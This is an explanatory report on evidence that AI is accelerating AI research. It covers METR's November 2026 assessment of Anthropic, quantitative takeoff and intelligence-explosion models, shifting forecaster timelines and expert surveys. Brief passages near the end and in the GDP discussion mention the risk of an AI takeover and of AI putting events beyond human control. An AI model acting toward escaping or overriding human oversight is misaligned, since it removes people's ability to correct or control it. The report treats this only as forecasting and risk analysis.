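In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR instead measured how fast the models improve and then looked for the reasons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also provided metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, analyses of the speedup from AI and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

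METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety. It could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

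METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also disclosed that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. For each estimate, the last column of the table shows how long ten years of progress at the earlier rate would take if the new rate lasted.

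| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Time for ten years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 5 years |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 3.3 to 7.7 years |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 5.3 years |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 3.6 to 6.7 years |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 3.4 to 9.1 years |
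| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 7.1 years |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 by varying assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR's confidence in a figure near two depends partly on evidence it could not publish.

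The starting point may also exaggerate the result. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which makes the later rate look higher by comparison.

However, the new data weaken the explanation that Mythos was a one-time jump. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and these continued the faster trend. METR dated these models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

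The lower figure for all developers fits better with the nearly straight line that Epoch AI found for public models up to June. METR says the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even if only Anthropic has doubled its pace, its rate could determine when transformative AI becomes possible, provided that it stays ahead.

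### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled, it would be roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR says this guess is substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

It is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Larger training runs are therefore a poor explanation for the lasting change, although one unusually large model could still account for part of the gain at Mythos.

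Anthropic employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

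A twelvefold speedup for individuals and a twofold speedup for the company may seem contradictory. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they could fit together. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation goes through each input to AI progress:

- **Software:** if computing power and better software used to contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, they add up as 1 + 1 = 2. Doubling the total to 4 while computing power still contributes 1 requires software to contribute 3, so software progress has to triple. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.
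- **Labour:** finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain then takes four to nine times the labour.
- **Diminishing returns:** faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

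She uses "ten times the labour" to mean that each researcher would experience ten days for every day in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would have to coordinate.

The match with the Slack polls is not strong confirmation, because Cotra's result depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 6.3 times the labour if labour and experiments have equal weight, but 3.7 times if labour has a weight of 70%. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it cannot be evidence for that claim.

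Some economists expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel out most of the benefit of extra research labour. Tom Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strong version of this view, because labour increased faster than before while the growth of computing power did not speed up. He still thinks computing power could become the bottleneck later.

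This inference depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate of AI's share. Davidson accepts that part of the acceleration may have come from research becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning started to produce gains. If that explains most of the acceleration, the data are weak evidence on whether labour can make up for scarce computing power, and the acceleration might end when the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out.

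### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, reaching the threshold requires the company to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

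In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless considered its research significantly faster. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

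METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

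In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic changed its public position within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces this change through the company's filings for its planned sale of shares. In the first amendment, on November 2, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that the model had not met the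 threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner notes that these statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But they make the announcement weaker evidence of acceleration than it first appears. The announcement is a forecast by people who have seen the internal data but also stand to gain financially from selling shares.

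Cotra thinks METR's findings already put Anthropic over the threshold. She may be right, but METR and the policy use different baselines. METR's is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch, while the policy's is the fastest rate sustained before AI helped much. If the policy's baseline is 20% higher than METR's, a doubling by METR's measure would be an acceleration of only 1.67 times by the policy's.

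### Narayanan's objection

In September, Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, objected to the conclusions people were drawing from Anthropic's automation chart. Posting on Substack as aisnakeoil, he wrote that people tend to conflate delegating a task with automating it, automating tasks with automating the whole process, automating the process with speeding up progress, and faster progress with recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

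Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected output to grow enormously and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan expects the same when AI takes over the tasks of AI research. He expects people to do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks and to remain the bottleneck.

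The size of this bottleneck depends on the share of the original work that people keep. If they keep a share *h* and AI does the rest instantly, labour speeds up by a factor of at most 1/*h*. The limit is fourfold if people keep a quarter of the work and tenfold if they keep a tenth. Anthropic's figure of 26% would by itself imply that people get only 1.35 times as much done, assuming AI does that share of the work with no human time and leaves the rest unchanged. A speedup as large as the one Cotra infers would therefore require AI to save a lot of time on the work that people still lead.

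METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". This supports Narayanan's view on automation. Narayanan also quotes a similar statement from OpenAI about the industry: "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today."

Yet METR estimates that the models were improving twice as fast. Progress can evidently speed up before companies automate the whole process, if AI makes the people involved productive enough. Narayanan's warning still applies to inferring faster progress from the share of code or tasks that AI handles, but it applies much less to METR, which measured the pace of improvement separately.

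Another part of his objection is harder to test. He describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas. He argues that real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, and a company could raise its score quickly while neglecting the less obvious idea that would matter most in ten years. One year of benchmark scores could not show whether such neglect has begun to slow progress.

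### What the redactions leave unsettled

The missing evidence matters most for working out what caused the acceleration. METR's public text gives its guess of 80% but, as Cotra notes, not the reasons for it. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR saw but could not describe include key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Without them, outsiders cannot check how much of the gain came from AI, from hiring or from a good year for reinforcement learning. METR also does not break the acceleration down by stage of training, which might have shown whether AI helps with the scarcest kind of work or mainly with the coding that supports it.

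Readers also cannot judge how long the faster pace will last. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks and the forecasts. If the pace doubles for only one year, every later date comes one year sooner, whereas a permanent doubling halves the remaining wait.

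Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company trying to protect its advantage would make the same argument.

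Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not settle the argument. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to read it. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If they independently reached figures similar to METR's, the estimate would no longer depend on the judgement of one small group, even if the underlying data stayed private.

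## Models of how steady progress could lead to a slow or a fast transition

If AI speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, the pace of progress depends partly on the progress already made. A small difference in the strength of this feedback can determine whether the transition takes a few years or many decades. Researchers have built several models of the feedback, and the main ones can produce a fast transition without any sudden breakthrough.

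### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. AI Impacts points out that people rarely specify what would show that a takeoff has happened. In 2018, Christiano used economic statistics to define a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

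Even in the slow case, the economy would grow about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, output would double in four years, then in two, then in one. Christiano would still call this a slow takeoff, even though the economy would be eight times as large after seven years.

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, traced most of the disagreement to what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. He argued that a company able to build AI that doubles the economy in a year could probably have built a somewhat worse but still very valuable version earlier. He thought going from AI that allows growth of 50% a year to AI that allows 100% would take years rather than months.

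Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has larger effects sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 on both views, gradual progress brings large effects earlier, perhaps in 2035. But someone who expects a sudden takeoff may also expect superintelligence in 2030, in which case AI would transform the world sooner under a sudden takeoff. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to expect large effects before superintelligence, but it does not establish when either will happen.

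### The case for a sudden takeoff

People who expect a sudden takeoff often cite human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but only humans build rockets. If AI has a similar threshold, a small improvement might turn a system of little use into an overwhelming one. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so it could have left an easy improvement unused for a long time. AI companies do select for useful abilities and would probably find such an improvement early.

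The evidence since 2018 fits his reply fairly well. Systems far below human level at many tasks are already valuable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing tenfold a year even after it passed $10 billion. But the world economy has not grown at anything like 19%.

Bottlenecks could explain this. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on GDP until it was almost transformative, because the parts of the economy without AI would hold back the rest. As with research labour, if people still do a share *h* of the work, output can rise to at most 1/*h* times its original level, so it can grow greatly only once *h* is small.

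If AI takes over another 10% of the original work each year, output reaches 1.25 times its starting level after two years, 2.5 times after six, five times after eight and ten times after nine. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output doubles over the four years from year two to year six, before it first doubles in a single year, between years eight and nine. Growth still rises from 11% to 100% a year, although automation advances at a constant pace. If AI's share of the work instead went from 15% to 50% to 95% in successive years, output would go from 1.2 to 2 to 20 times its original level, and the first one-year doubling would come with almost no warning. Bottlenecks therefore make a takeoff sudden only if automation also speeds up.

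History gives Christiano some support. AI Impacts found only two periods in which world output seems to have doubled over some interval without first doubling over an interval four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution would have counted as slow by his test. However, estimates of prehistoric output are extremely rough.

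Kokotajlo has objected to using GDP at all, arguing that AI could put events beyond human control before it shows up in growth statistics. In that case, a government that waited for GDP to double in four years would act too late.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his account of the main lessons, describes the framework behind the estimate. It assumes that capabilities rise continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms, which rules out jumps.

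Like biological anchors, the model starts with the effective compute needed to train an AI that could do everything. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI that could do 20% of the tasks would take 10,000 times less. He then simulates how quickly developers would get from the lower amount to the higher one as investment rises and AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms.

According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year of full automation. Feedback from AI accounts for only part of this speed. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate Crox found for 2020 to 2025, it would increase 10,000-fold in 3.9 years without further acceleration. At the 3.6-fold rate Cotra assumed, the same increase would take 7.2 years.

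The 10,000-fold gap is much less certain than the growth rate, because nobody knows how much effective compute the last and hardest tasks require. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a 100-fold gap would close in less than two years and a million-fold gap in almost six. Davidson's model also covers only what AI could readily do, and firms might take much longer to put it to use.

### Feedback with a fixed supply of chips

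Chips take years to manufacture and install, but a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately. Models of rapid feedback therefore often hold computing power fixed to test whether software progress could accelerate by itself.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard version, which adapts a theory of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much research labour AI can supply per unit of computing power. If *L* is the total amount of research labour, software improves at a rate of

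d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but it is usually lower because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour equals computing power *C* multiplied by *A*. Substituting *C* × *A* for *L* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate of software:

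growth rate = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β).

With *C* fixed, growth is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Better software supplies more researchers, but the remaining problems are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.65 and β is 0.5. When software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.65, or 1.57, and the harder problems multiply it by 2^−0.5, or 0.71. Together they make progress 11% faster, so the next doubling takes about 0.90 times as long. If the two values are swapped, λ − β is −0.15 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the one before.

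In both cases, let the first doubling take 12 months. The table shows how long software would take to reach various multiples of its starting level.

| Improvement in software | λ − β = 0.15 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 4.1 years | 5 years | 6.2 years |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 6.5 years | 10 years | 16.7 years |
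| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 8.9 years | 20 years | 64 years |

None of these paths contains a jump, and an observer could hardly tell them apart in the first few years. The second doubling takes 10.8 months in the accelerating case and 13.3 months in the slowing one, a difference that ordinary noise in benchmark scores could easily hide. But the accelerating case reaches a thousandfold improvement ten years earlier than the slowing case, and a millionfold improvement 55 years earlier.

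In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take only 10.1 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Something would stop the process first, though perhaps only after software had improved enormously.

One likely limit is what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to produce a better AI that then contributes to the next improvement. Training runs can take three months or more. In the accelerating case, each doubling would take less than three months once about 7.8 years had passed. Progress might continue to accelerate, because each new generation could still bring a larger gain than the last, but it could not become infinite on a particular date unless the generation time also shrank towards zero.

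Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion in labour, because *A* measures only how much work the AI can do. If the AI also became more intelligent, it could progress faster than the model predicts.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Economists often express the condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β. The process sustains itself with fixed computing power if *r* is above 1. In the examples above, *r* is 1.3 and 0.77.

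*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else held back progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about 18 months, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. This is much faster than in the table because the result depends on the starting pace and the size of λ − β as well as its sign.

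The estimates come from limited historical data, and Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

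The standard model may be wrong to treat AI labour as a single quantity, so that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students could then do better research than Alec Radford. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power.

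Progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of cases led to an explosion.

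The rate of efficiency progress matters most. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, while one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Two people who agree about everything AI can do now will therefore still disagree about the feedback if one puts algorithmic progress at 30% a year and the other puts it at 16-fold a year.

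Tadepalli's 49% also doesn't account for a serious obstacle, the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If labour and experiments contribute equally and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, a λ of 0.65 is effectively halved to 0.325. That lowers λ − β from 0.15 to −0.175, so progress slows instead of accelerating.

Better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need, which would restore some of the feedback. This depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they find no clear evidence that they must. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other discoveries may work only at full scale.

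In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) makes the most direct case against the loop. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the present pace requires exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

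METR's findings six weeks later weakened this last point but did not refute the rest, because AI can speed up research without making the process self-sustaining. As companies hand over more tasks to AI, progress speeds up, and it may stay at the faster pace or slow again once the easier ideas run out.

Naam estimates the strength of the feedback loop at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, far below the 1.2 to 1.9 estimated by Chan and colleagues. Some of the difference may arise because Naam is judging the loop while people still do much of the research, whereas Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all of it. A weak loop could become a strong one as automation advances, though nobody has yet observed this.

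Weak feedback would still bring transformative AI closer, because the supply of chips is in fact growing. In the formula above, if computing power grows at a steady rate and *r* is below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by

1 / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is in Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2, software would progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast, and ten years of progress would take eight or nine. An *r* of 0.77, which made progress slow down when the supply of chips was fixed, would eventually make it more than four times as fast with a growing supply. AI could therefore shorten the wait considerably without an intelligence explosion.

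Naam expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. The introduction to his essay on the blog Noahpinion goes further and predicts that AI in 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The story is faster than the group's median forecast, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and other members expected it later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

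The group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It simulates how AI gradually takes over coding and then the choice of research projects, and how each step affects the growth of effective compute. The group has revised its forecasts several times since, for these milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
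- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table follows the forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The milestone changes between some rows, so the dates are not all directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
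|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one at 80% success. He made this second change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so it reflects his judgement about the threshold rather than new evidence about the pace.

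By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred to track "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. A simple version of their method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder. A doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030. If current uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range from METR's second programmer experiment, the date moves to about May 2029. Kokotajlo based the figure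 of 2 partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, but participants in METR's trial had greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up.

The August model also included the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely, and that the group had overlooked it until recently. Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for similar mistakes. His 90th percentile for an automated coder was October 2070, compared with April 2030 for Kokotajlo. Although they used the same model, they disagreed far more about slow outcomes than about fast ones.

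In April, the group also estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, it estimated 70–90%. These figures combine very different measures, some of which, such as data centre construction, show little about what AI can do. By the group's estimates, AI was speeding up research much less than in the scenario.

### The November 2026 revision

METR's report reversed that comparison. Its estimates imply that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

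All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo expected one soonest and gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters now give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They checked the new date with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
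|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 speedup | February 2027 |

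The straight-line method is the most relevant to incremental progress. It assumes that AI's ability to choose good research directions keeps improving at the recent rate, with no jump and no further acceleration from automation. The date still falls in 2027. If the method is sound, the intelligence explosion could begin after a period of ordinary improvement.

But most of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, from METR or from the company and its employees, so a mistake in these data would affect several methods at once. Past research judgement is also hard to measure, and the remaining part of the job may be the hardest to learn.

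The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues obtained it by discarding the runs of their model that did not reach a speedup of 1.7, even though reaching it was very unlikely under the model. The remaining runs may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the runs that were left gave later dates. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They also warned of possible errors and reached no firm conclusion about why the earlier model had failed.

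Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should have moved earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. When growth is exponential, small errors in measuring its acceleration can move the predicted date a lot. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down.

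Cotra argues for an even shorter wait. If the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, with faster research soon producing AI that speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, one doubling of the pace does not establish that another will follow.

### Christiano's views in 2026

Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year when he spoke as a private citizen in November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That is far higher than his forecasts for extremely powerful AI in an earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, which were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

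His main reason was the feedback that would come from automating AI development, which he told Patel could rapidly increase the quality and quantity of the labour that goes into it (quoted by Mowshowitz). He thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop working on algorithms immediately. If they did, the forecasts for 2027 would no longer apply, because those forecasts assume that nobody slows down.

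Christiano's one in three estimate also means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year. If it did, takeoff might be fast by his 2018 definition, because the economy is still growing at ordinary rates and has not gone through a four-year doubling. This could happen even if AI had improved smoothly throughout. Takeoff would still be slow if superintelligent AI took so long to build factories and gain people's trust that output completed a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

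## What surveys and forecasters expect, and how accurate they have been

The forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 study the question closely, and many of them know each other. Larger and more diverse groups have given much later dates for similar milestones, though most answered before the progress of 2026.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. 2,778 researchers took part in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) in October 2023. Some estimated when the world would have high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when it would reach full automation of labor, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human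 workers.

The combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers and 2060 in the 2022 survey of 738. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same period, the 50% date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

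Some respondents gave the years when they expected the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave probabilities for fixed years, which tends to produce later dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, differences in framing like this can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

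The 69-year gap between the two medians is harder to explain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The gap is also too large to be due to chance, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and received 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation.

Part of the reason may be that "automation" suggests adoption by employers. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but the question is still easy to misread. Sarma and colleagues misread it when they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The order of the questions may also matter. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated dates for particular occupations, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the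 last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than somebody considering "every task" in the abstract.

The answers to the two questions are much closer for the near future. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years later. So most of the disagreement is about how long the hardest remaining work could take. Adamczewski merges the two sets of answers into one estimate. This makes sense given the definitions, but the merged date falls between two answers that cannot both be right.

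All of these forecasts date from 2023, before reasoning models existed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on a newer round, from 2024, and its full title describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Those respondents also answered before the coding agents of late 2025 appeared.

### The AAAI survey

People who expect a long wait often cite a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of its 475 survey respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

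The AAAI did not ask for a date, so the 76% would include a researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea and expects it within three years. "Scaling up" is also narrower than incremental improvement. Some respondents may have pictured only larger models and more data, without reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. And the question was about AGI, so it leaves open whether AI could transform the world by automating AI research without being good at most other work.

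The survey gives some support to the intuition that transformative AI is a long way off without a breakthrough, but it measured doubts about whether present methods can ever reach AGI, not about how fast they improve.

### The expert panel and Metaculus

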